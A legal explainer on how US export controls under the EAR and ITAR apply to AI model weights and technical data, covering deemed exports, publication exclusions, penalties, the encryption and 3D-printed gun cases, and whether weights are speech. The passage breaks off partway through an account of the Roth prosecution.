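# Export controls on AI model weights and technical data: when sharing model details can be a crime

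## How US export law controls information

US export controls are the federal rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. They also cover some conversations that take place entirely within the United States. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco draws a controlled chip design on a whiteboard and explains it to a colleague, an Indian citizen on a US work visa. Under the law, the engineer has exported the design to India. If that export needed a license and nobody had obtained one, she has broken federal law. If she also knew her conduct was unlawful, she has committed a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

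This is called a deemed export. It matters to AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign nationals and much of what the companies own is know-how and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its code let anyone run it). Deciding whether a particular weight file or training method is "controlled" takes several steps, and the steps depend on which of two sets of rules applies.

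### Two sets of rules

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act (AECA). ITAR covers weapons and other military items, called "defense articles", and "defense services", which include training or helping a foreigner to design, build or use such an item. State maintains the US Munitions List of controlled items and needs the Defense Department's agreement to add to it. Under *Part 120—Purpose and Definitions* of the Code of Federal Regulations, State can extend control to an item not yet on the list if it gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage". A buyer's civilian purpose does not by itself take an item outside ITAR. State rearranged these definitions in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a rule published in the Federal Register, so older court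 opinions cite them under different section numbers.

Nearly everything else falls to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, covers every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world, unless another agency has sole control of the item or one of a handful of exclusions applies. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology. Being "subject to the EAR" only means that Commerce has jurisdiction, and other parts of the regulations set the license requirements. A stapler, for example, is subject to the EAR, but nobody needs a license to mail one to France.

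Most of those requirements apply to items on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), in which the first digit gives the category (4 is computers) and the letter gives the type of item (D is software, E is technology). From January 2025 until November 2026, the list included ECCN 4E091 for closed model weights, meaning weights that the developer has not published. Commerce thus classified these weights as computer technology rather than software. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99.

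The EAR does not cover items that the State Department exclusively controls, so a given document should fall under one regime or the other. If it is unclear which regime applies, a company can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling.

### What counts as information, and as releasing it

Each regime has its own word for controlled know-how, and the EAR's is "technology". BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, defines the term as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, photographs and speech.

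Information that does not meet the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR at all, except under the rules on foreign boycotts. A company's revenue, release dates and internal disputes over safety ordinarily fall outside the definition, even if the company wants to keep them secret, because they don't help anyone build or run a model. "Non-proprietary system descriptions" are also outside the EAR.

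ITAR's term is "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists four kinds of it:

- information required to design, develop, make, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defense article;
- classified information relating to defense articles or services, or to certain military items on the Commerce list;
- information under an invention secrecy order;
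- software directly related to defense articles.

Technical data does not include general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, basic marketing material on what a product is for, or general descriptions of a system.

Both regimes regulate the "release" of controlled information, which ordinarily happens in one of two ways. A person can talk or write to a foreigner about the information, or let the foreigner inspect something that reveals it. Inspection counts only if it reveals the controlled information, so there is no release when a visitor walks past a rack of servers and learns nothing technical. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a compliance guide, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical routes.

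Both the EAR and ITAR have specific rules for sharing passwords and decryption keys, and ITAR's are stricter. Under the EAR, sharing a password needs authorization if the person sharing it knows this would lead to an unauthorized release. Under ITAR, giving a password to a foreigner needs authorization if the password *can* give access to the data in unencrypted form. Sending an unclassified file abroad or storing it on a foreign server is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a high enough standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it and keeps it out of certain countries.

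The EAR and ITAR also differ on object code, the compiled form of software that a machine runs. Under the EAR, showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague inside the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not. Emailing that object code to someone abroad is still an export. ITAR's definition has no exception for object code, so software directly related to a defense article is technical data in either form.

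### Who is foreign, and from where

An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a "protected individual" such as a recognized refugee or asylee. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list tourists, students, businesspeople, researchers, diplomats and airline crew as examples of people the rule covers. Having a work visa, an employment contract or ten years at the company doesn't change a person's status, but getting a green card does. If an employer needs a license to share technical information with a colleague, it can therefore stop needing one once that colleague becomes a permanent resident.

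Foreign companies and governments are foreign persons as well. So are international organizations.

License requirements under the EAR vary by country, so a release to a foreign person must be assigned to a country. The EAR and ITAR do this differently, which can be decisive for people with more than one passport. Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe this as a general policy that the last status obtained governs. Under ITAR, the release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency.

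Suppose a researcher was born a Chinese citizen, became a Canadian citizen, and now works in California on a visa. The Commerce Department treats her as Canadian, so she may receive technology that may go to Canada without a license. The State Department treats her as both Canadian and Chinese, even if she gave up her Chinese citizenship decades ago. China is on State's list of proscribed countries, for which most ITAR exemptions are unavailable, so in practice she often won't be able to receive technical data.

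### Published work and fundamental research

Two exclusions cover most of the technical information that people share freely. One covers published information. Technology is outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is usually enough. ITAR has a similar exclusion for the public domain, but its provision for unlimited public release assumes that the relevant government department has approved the release. The disputes over encryption code, gun files and free speech began with that provision.

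The other exclusion is for fundamental research, and the work of AI laboratories fits it only partly. The EAR define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that arises from such research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the EAR, so they can discuss it with a foreign colleague before the paper comes out.

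Private companies can qualify for the fundamental research exclusion under the EAR but not under ITAR, which limits it to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States (University of South Florida, *Resources for SRAs*). An AI company working on something covered by the Munitions List therefore cannot use the exclusion, even if it plans to publish its work.

Even under the EAR, the exclusion depends on the company's choice. Once a company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, the technology in it becomes subject to the EAR. If the company later lifts the restriction, the exclusion applies again. So the EAR covers a training method that the company has decided to keep to itself but not a very similar one headed for a conference paper, though being covered does not mean that anyone needs a license. An employee who has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement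 has accepted a restriction for proprietary reasons, and her own view that the result ought to be public probably does not bring it within the exclusion.

Research can still qualify for the exclusion if it is reviewed before publication. A company can briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, and a sponsor can check that researchers have not inadvertently disclosed proprietary information it supplied. Research voluntarily submitted to US government review also qualifies, provided that its release follows the outcome of the review. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology supplied for use in the research. If a company gives such technology to a visiting researcher for fundamental research, the transfer is treated like any other release.

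### Five questions, in order

A disclosure becomes a crime only if it gets through a series of questions, and it can drop out at any of them.

1. Is the information subject to the rules at all? It has to be technology or technical data, and no exclusion can apply. Besides published work and fundamental research, the EAR exclude what is in patents and what universities teach in catalog courses.

2. Is it on a list? Under ITAR it has to relate to something on the Munitions List. Under the EAR it needs an ECCN, and most technology entries are narrower than they look, since they cover only the information that is peculiarly responsible for a listed item's controlled performance. EAR99 technology usually needs no license. There are ways around the list, though. Commerce restricts dealings with embargoed countries and blacklisted organizations, and it restricts support for weapons of mass destruction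 and some military-intelligence work. It can also send one named party an "is-informed letter" telling it that it needs a license for specified exports.

3. Does this recipient or destination need a license? Under the EAR that depends on why the item is on the list and which country is involved, so an engineer may be free to explain a design to a British colleague and not to a Chinese one. Under ITAR there is little to look up. Every export of technical data needs State's approval, whatever the country, unless an exemption applies.

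4. Does an exception apply? The EAR have license exceptions, each with its own conditions, and ITAR has exemptions. The ITAR exemptions come with paperwork even when the export is a conversation. Someone who relies on one to explain technical data aloud has to complete a written certification and keep it for five years.

5. Was the act willful? This is what separates a crime from a civil violation. Broadly, the person must have known that the conduct was unlawful, and courts have had to decide how much of the law a defendant needs to have known.

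Willfulness is different from "knowledge", which the EAR defines and which concerns facts. A person "knows" a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true. An investigator can infer that awareness if she consciously disregarded facts she had or deliberately avoided finding out. An engineer who deliberately avoids learning where her colleague is from may therefore "know" it, but that alone would not show that she knew a license was required.

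The first four questions are enough for civil liability. Commerce can fine someone who made an honest mistake about an ECCN.

An employee who works through the list and finds she needs a license will have trouble getting one by herself. The State Department considers applications only from parties that have registered with it, and registration is for businesses that make or export defense articles or provide defense services. In practice, she would have to get permission through her employer, which is of limited use if she wants to speak because of a dispute with that employer.

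### Penalties

The maximum criminal penalty under ECRA is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The AECA has the same maximums. A prosecutor can charge several releases as separate counts, each with its own maximum.

The government can impose civil penalties without proving willfulness. Under the EAR, Commerce can impose up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The main ITAR maximum is higher, at about $1.27 million per violation or twice the transaction value. Agencies normally raise these amounts each January for inflation. The White House budget office called off the 2026 increase in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* because a government shutdown had left agencies without the October 2025 price data, so the 2025 amounts still apply.

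The large settlements come from the provision that allows fines of twice the transaction's value. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over exports of machinery to China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that BIS called it the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed, and that it reflected the statutory maximum. David Peters, who leads export enforcement at Commerce, has nonetheless argued that ECRA's fines are too low, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

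None of this applies neatly to an individual who shares information in conversation. A conversation between colleagues has no price, so twice its value is presumably nothing and the maximum penalty is the fixed amount, $374,474. That is still ruinous for most people, and for an engineer the other sanctions could matter as much. Commerce can deny a person export privileges, which bars her from transactions under the EAR. State generally treats anyone under indictment for an export offense as ineligible to take part in activities that ITAR regulates, even before a conviction and even if the indictment is under ECRA and involves purely commercial technology.

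### How this differs from classification

US law restricts some dangerous information that is not classified, though people who have never handled government secrets tend to assume otherwise. Under Executive Order 13526, an authorized official decides to classify particular information, and the documents then carry markings. A person who wants access needs a clearance and signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing anything. The government has therefore told her several times that the information is classified before she is able to leak it.

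Export controls can apply to information without a stamp or a prior decision about the particular document. Technology controlled under the EAR can sit unlabeled in a shared folder among files that are free to share. Under ITAR, classified information is only one of the four kinds of technical data. An engineer's own unclassified notes can also be technical data, from the moment she writes them, if they contain what someone would need to build a defense article.

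The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also bind individual employees directly. They define "you" as any person, "including a natural person", of any nationality. An employer may have a compliance department and export licenses, and may also be liable, but the employee has her own duty not to make an unlicensed export, even if she never agreed to it. A confidentiality agreement may bear on whether research counts as fundamental and on what the employee knew, but an export charge does not require one.

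A person who wants to share technical information must therefore classify it first or rely on someone who has. She can ask the government for help. BIS issues classifications and advisory opinions. Under its commodity jurisdiction procedure, State promises a preliminary response within 10 working days, and applicants can request faster handling if they have no final answer after 45 days. However, a BIS classification does not establish that the item is subject to the EAR, and State's advisory opinions do not bind the department. This uncertainty helps defendants somewhat, since it is hard to prove that someone knowingly broke a rule whose application was unclear, but it is less helpful to someone deciding beforehand whether to share information.

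Export law is in one respect more permissive than the rules on classified information, which bar a cleared official from passing a secret to an American who lacks clearance. Under export law, anyone in the United States may pass controlled technology or technical data to any US citizen or green-card holder in the country without a license or a stated reason, as long as the recipient is not being used to get it to a foreigner.

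The criminal statutes are also separate. Part 120's list of relevant crimes includes the AECA and ECRA separately from the espionage provisions that prosecutors use for leaks of defense secrets. Giving a classified missile drawing to a foreign officer can violate both kinds of law. If the drawing is unclassified and unmarked, an engineer who shows it to a graduate student on a visa without first getting the State Department's approval can be prosecuted under the export statutes alone.

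## Publishing controlled files: encryption code and 3D-printed gun designs

If the exemption for published information covers any file posted on the internet, anyone can escape the controls by posting one. But requiring a license before posting lets officials decide in advance what Americans may publish. This is called a prior restraint, and under the First Amendment courts are more hostile to it than to punishment after the fact. The government and its critics have argued about this since the 1970s, first over encryption and then over guns. Courts have never fully settled the question, partly because the government tends to change its rules while a case is pending.

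### The warning to cryptographers

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was preparing a symposium with several papers on powerful new encryption methods. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the society beforehand, warning that the presentations might expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the AECA. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications.

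The researchers had not used classified material, but Meyer's reading was plausible because encryption was on the Munitions List and ITAR seemed to require a license before anyone gave technical data to a foreigner. The symposium went ahead, and Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his graduate students' papers himself on a university lawyer's advice. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the government did apply its technical-data rules to academic research at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners could attend them.

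President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether this was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on such questions, answered in May 1978. Its opinion, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that ITAR imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint, because scientists needed a license to publish their own ideas about cryptography and had no meaningful safeguards if State refused. The office thought the scheme might be constitutional if State adopted a more precise standard for granting and refusing licenses and the government had to go to court promptly whenever it blocked a publication.

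State tried to narrow the rules instead. The office reviewed the draft in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) and concluded that whether State could require a license depended on the speaker's relationship with the foreigner. State could require one from a company that had agreed to help a foreign firm. The leading example was Edler Industries, an American aerospace company that contracted to give a French firm technical help, applied for licenses, and sent the information even after State refused them. Prosecutors won a conviction, but in 1978 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial. It held that the First Amendment does not protect that kind of assistance, but that the trial judge had read ITAR too broadly. The data had to relate "significantly and directly"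 to specific items on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, Edler must have known, or had reason to know, that the French firm intended the prohibited use.

The office concluded, however, that State generally could not require a license from people with no connection to any foreign enterprise, unless there was something like a grave and immediate threat to national security. Its examples were a university lecturer and an engineer who discusses matters of theoretical interest with visiting foreign friends. This held even if they had reason to believe that a listener would take the information abroad and that someone there would use it to make weapons. The office said its answer might change if the data had only military uses. Later that month, the Office of Legal Counsel applied the same analysis to Commerce's rules on technical data.

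The State Department's next draft covered every disclosure of technical data to a foreign person in the United States unless an exemption applied. In *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the Office of Legal Counsel welcomed a new exemption for a company's full-time foreign employees, but noted that it did not cover part-time staff, students, conference guests or friends. The office wrote that the willfulness requirement might in practice protect people who disclosed data to these groups, but it could not be certain.

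These opinions help an AI employee who explains a training method to a foreign friend over dinner, because her situation is much closer to that of the engineer at home than to Edler's. They help her less if she sends the same method to a foreign laboratory that has offered her a job. The opinions are also only advice within the executive branch, so a judge or a later Justice Department can ignore them.

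### Zimmermann and Karn

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread over the internet to other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a license. Prosecutors dropped the matter in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no jury decided whether he had committed a crime by giving away software that other people then copied abroad. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the PGP source code as a book, which anyone could carry out of the country.

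In February 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether its export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several encryption algorithms. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and the department classified it as a defense article. He lost two internal appeals and sued.

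In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government on every point. The AECA bars courts from reviewing the designation of defense articles, and Richey held that the bar extends to the State Department's decision that a particular item falls within the list. He relied partly on a criminal appeal over laser mirrors, in which the Ninth Circuit had refused to review the equivalent decision by the Commerce Department. A defendant who thinks officials misread the list may therefore have trouble getting a court to review their decision.

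The bar does not extend to constitutional claims, so Richey had to consider the First Amendment. He assumed without deciding that source code is speech. But the government was controlling the diskette because it feared that foreign intelligence targets would use such software to hide their communications, not because it disliked the ideas on it. Richey therefore treated the rule as "content-neutral" and applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict speech no more than necessary. This is a form of intermediate scrutiny, which the government can often satisfy, whereas it usually fails strict scrutiny, the test for rules aimed at content.

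Karn objected that the algorithms were already available abroad. Richey answered that the President had judged the spread of encryption products harmful, and that a court should not second-guess foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, since a reader of the book would have to scan or type in the code before using it.

Karn appealed, but in late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The appeals court sent the case back because of the change, and the case ended without an appellate decision on whether Richey was right.

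### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein had more success in court, at least for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and in source code. He later wrote instructions in English for programming a computer to use it. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it told him he needed a license for all three. After he sued in 1995, the department said it had not meant to restrict the paper.

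The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code was speech and that ITAR's licensing requirement was a prior restraint on it. After Clinton moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department, Patel reached the same conclusion about the department's regulations, the EAR. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, her August 1997 injunction protected Bernstein and anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. The injunction never took effect because she suspended it while the government appealed.

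On appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), which people still cite as the case that established that code is speech. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely to other people. The government argued that source code can also control a machine, but Fletcher rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection. Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code.

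After finding that the rules applied to expression, Fletcher examined the licensing process. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, and they had no more specific guidance. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could not go to court. Fletcher held that a scheme with so much discretion and so few safeguards was unconstitutional whatever the government's motive, so the government could not save the rules by arguing that they were content-neutral.

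Her ruling was narrower than people often assume. She said much software is surely not expressive, and she left open the status of object code because Snuffle did not involve any. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code to encrypt things, not to read, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own academic work.

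The decision lasted less than five months. In a brief order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion, so no court has to follow it. The rehearing never took place. As Bernstein recounts on his website, cr.yp.to, the government added a large exception to its rules, and the case went back to Patel. According to *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003), a Justice Department lawyer told Patel in 2002 that the government would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research. She dismissed the case the following year and said that Bernstein could return if a serious threat of enforcement arose.

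The appellate ruling that still stands, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), came from Ohio. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Commerce told him that four of his five programs needed an export license. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a license, but he needed one for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that its practical effects matter in deciding how far the government may restrict it. The court chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harms are real and that the rule will directly reduce them. Commerce had just loosened its rules, so the court sent the case back, and no court went on to decide whether the old rules had been constitutional.

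In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, extended the idea that code is speech to object code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a copyright case about a program that unlocked DVDs. But it upheld an order forbidding a website to post the program, because the order targeted what the program did. So a court can agree that a file is speech and still let the government stop someone from posting it.

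### Defense Distributed

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted design files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department wrote to Wilson that the files might be technical data under ITAR and told him to take them down until he had a commodity jurisdiction ruling. He took them down, but people had already downloaded them roughly 100,000 times. The department took two years to confirm that ITAR covered the pistol's design files.

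Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would let it publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld the refusal by two to one without deciding whether the State Department had violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that waiting would do the group only temporary harm, while foreigners who got the files would have them forever. Judge Edith Jones dissented and would have treated the department's demand as a prior restraint on domestic speech. The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in January 2018.

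The majority's reasoning would apply to almost any digital file, including model weights, because nobody can reliably recall a file after publishing it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to publish first and win the constitutional argument later.

In a June 2018 settlement, the State Department agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files, to take files of this kind off the Munitions List, and to pay about $40,000 of the group's costs. A group of states sued, and on 31 July, the day before Wilson had planned to publish, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission. In November 2019 he struck it down because the department had not given Congress the notice that the AECA requires and had not adequately explained why it had changed its position.

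In January 2020 State and Commerce issued broader rules that moved most non-military firearms, and the technical data for them, to the EAR. The states sued again and won another injunction covering the gun files. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted it by two to one. Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to add items to the Munitions List, and the majority held that this bar, which had earlier defeated Karn's challenge, also covers decisions to remove them.

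New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged that law too, and lost in the Third Circuit in 2026. The court refused to treat all code as speech. It said that courts must consider what the particular code does and how people use it, and it found that the group had not alleged enough to show that its files communicated anything. Anyone who argues that model weights are speech will have to address this ruling, although it was not an export case.

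### What counts as published now

The EAR's exclusion, in section 734.7, covers material released through open websites, open subscriptions, public libraries and conferences that the interested public can attend. It also covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, with the intention of making it public if it is accepted for publication. An author can therefore send an unpublished draft to a foreign journal or newspaper.

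Encryption code and 3D-printed gun designs get special treatment. The EAR continue to cover published encryption software unless its source code is publicly available. An author whose code uses non-standard cryptography must also email the code's web address to Commerce and the NSA. These requirements are what remains of the rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged.

The other exception came with the 2020 transfer of firearms to Commerce. The EAR still cover a file posted online if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver. The rule does not cover a printed book of gun plans. This distinction is similar to the one State had made between Schneier's textbook and Karn's diskette.

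Neither carve-out mentions AI, and 4E091 did not cover published weights even while it was in force. But the exclusion for published material is only a regulation, and Commerce has already amended it once to keep control of gun files. The department could try to do the same for weights, and would then have to defend the change against a First Amendment challenge.

ITAR has its own list of what counts as public domain, in section 120.34. Information qualifies if people can get it at newsstands, bookstores or libraries, through open subscriptions, from patents, or at an open conference in the United States. The section does not mention the internet. Its catch-all category is public release with government approval. A blog post does not obviously fit any other category, so the State Department could argue that Wilson needed its permission.

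In June 2015, a month after Defense Distributed sued, State proposed to make explicit that technical data would not count as public domain if someone had released it without authorization from State, the Defense Department or another official with the power to give it. State also proposed to forbid anyone who knew of an unauthorized release from spreading the data further. It described the approval requirement as a clearer statement of existing law. Many commenters called it a prior restraint, and State left the proposal out of the rule it issued in 2016. The current text is therefore less strict than State's reading of it, and anyone who posts technical data without asking for approval is relying on a court to follow the text.

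### Files that leak

Suppose an employee posts her company's proprietary training code on a public website, and the code is subject to Commerce's export controls. Thousands of strangers download it, and some send it abroad. They have a good argument that they are not exporting anything controlled, because the test in section 734.7 is whether technology is available to the public without restrictions. The section does not mention who made it available or whether the owner agreed. The government could reply that the company never lifted its restrictions and that a leaker cannot lift them on its behalf. That reading is possible, but it would make a stranger's liability depend on a confidentiality agreement he has never seen.

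In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA models under a license that restricted their use, and within about a week somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but anyone who wanted a copy could still get one. The Commerce Department had no specific control on weights at the time, so nobody had to decide whether the leaked weights counted as published.

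The Justice Department has been skeptical about reimposing export controls on information that is already public. In 1984, the State Department worried that one agency might release another agency's technical data without authority and so free it for export. Justice's Office of Legal Counsel replied that it did not see how the government could "recapture" the information, and that it could not conceive of circumstances in which restricting the export of public-domain information would be constitutional. The office was discussing releases by the government, so its reasoning applies to private leaks only by analogy.

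In a similar case in 1979, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive*, at the government's request, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had used public sources. The National Academies note that the injunction ended after a newspaper published similar information.

The employee is in a worse position than the strangers because she handles the code before it is published. The exclusion does not cover anything she does with it before then. If she first sends it to a friend in Berlin who has offered to upload it, she has exported it to Germany, and whether she needed a license depends on which control applies to the code.

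If she posts the code herself, her act is harder to classify. In questions and answers it used to attach to the EAR, Commerce told scientists that the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Read literally, that would exempt a leak too, since her post makes the code public. But Commerce was addressing authors who wanted to publish their own research. A prosecutor would argue that an exclusion meant for scholarship does not protect someone giving away her employer's secrets. Her lawyer would answer that the rule contains no such limit, and that a criminal court should resolve the doubt in her favor. I have found no court decision on the question.

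Under ITAR she has less freedom to publish, because the State Department's position is that posting technical data without approval is itself a violation. Even if the export rules allow her to publish, her employer and prosecutors could still use contract and trade-secret law against her.

### Are model weights speech?

The Supreme Court has not said whether model weights are speech, and the lawyers who write about it disagree. An essay in Lawfare makes the ambitious argument that large language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" and get strict scrutiny, because they model expressive activity and are built out of human expression. A more modest argument, which starts from *Junger*, is that researchers share weights so that others can study them, check results and build on them, much as programmers share code, and that a file does not lose protection because it also does something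 useful.

Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that what AI systems write is speech, not conduct. This only indirectly supports the claim that sharing weights is speech, because exporting something that produces speech, such as a printing press, is not necessarily speech itself.

The main argument against treating weights as protected speech is that people can't read them. Fletcher protected source code because people write it for other people to understand, and another essay in Lawfare uses her reasoning to argue against protecting weights, which only a machine can understand. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law on transmitting dangerous weights would target what they enable, since they generally express nothing. The Third Circuit's gun-file decision also supports this side. Researchers can extract some meaning from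 weights with special tools, but that is very different from reading a page of C.

I think the skeptics have the better of this for a bare weight file, though the answer may matter less than either side suggests.

 

The judges in *Karn* and *Junger* applied intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on publishing source code, and the Ninth Circuit did much the same when it rejected Chi Mak's First Amendment defense in a 2012 technical-data case. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, holds that courts have consistently protected code, but it is wrong to add that they applied strict scrutiny to restraints on publishing it. Model weights are unlikely to get stronger protection than source code, since they are far harder to read. Even so, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government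 only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

An employee who explains how a model works has a stronger First Amendment defense than one who copies the weights onto a drive. Bernstein's English instructions were easier to defend as speech than his encryption code, and a conversation about a training method is clearly speech.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that any regime that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The model for those protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the film may be banned. Judges disagree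 about whether that last duty applies to every kind of license. Officials also need definite standards, so that they cannot refuse a license merely because they dislike the applicant.

For weights, a definite standard might be a model's measured ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than a general appeal to national security. The deadline would be harder to set, because testing a new model for dangerous abilities takes time, and a release delayed for months may lose most of its value. A court would also need some way to examine classified evidence about the danger.

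The EAR's ordinary licensing process still falls short of this. ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review, and officials keep broad discretion over national security and foreign policy. Less formal arrangements can be worse. In October 2026, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not released its framework for what he calls de facto licensing of AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Without seeing the framework, they also can't check whether officials' decisions follow it.

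The government could try to avoid these requirements by arguing that a particular release is too dangerous to allow. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, two justices whose votes decided the outcome would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights on publication, which fits the "irreparable" part of that standard. Immediate damage is harder to show, because the damage usually depends on what someone else later does with the model. The Justice Department advised in 1981 that a reasonable fear of that kind of damage does not by itself remove protection from speech. The government would have a much better case against a model that could break into power grids on the day of its release than it had against Snuffle.

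This matters for criminal liability because a person may ignore an unconstitutional licensing law for speech and challenge it if she is prosecuted. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), when it reversed a civil rights leader's conviction for marching without a permit. An AI employee who published without a license could try the same defense. It would fail if the court decided that her file was not speech or that the licensing law's safeguards were adequate, and she would then have to argue that she did not act willfully.

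## Convictions for sharing unclassified defense data: Roth and Chi Mak

People charged with sharing technical data can rarely deny that they shared it, so the argument in court is usually about whether they did so willfully. Two engineers, John Reece Roth and Chi Mak, went to prison over unclassified military research, and their appeals helped settle what a defendant must have known to be convicted. Doli Pulungan, who tried to ship riflescopes abroad by an indirect route, won his appeal because prosecutors had proved that he meant to break a law, but not the one he was charged with breaking.

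### A professor and his graduate students

Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and specialized in plasma, an electrically conducting gas. He owned a minority stake in Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company that his former student Daniel Sherman helped run. In May 2004 Atmospheric won an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, devices meant to help control small military drones in flight. The contract had a design phase, followed by a phase of tests in a wind tunnel and then on a non-military aircraft. Roth worked on both phases as a consultant.

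In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit described a long series of warnings to Roth. Sherman told him early on that the Air Force would pay with "6.2" money, the Pentagon's budget category for applied research, and Roth knew this implied export controls. He signed a subcontract acknowledging that the project's second phase was subject to them. The contract documents also barred foreign nationals from the project.

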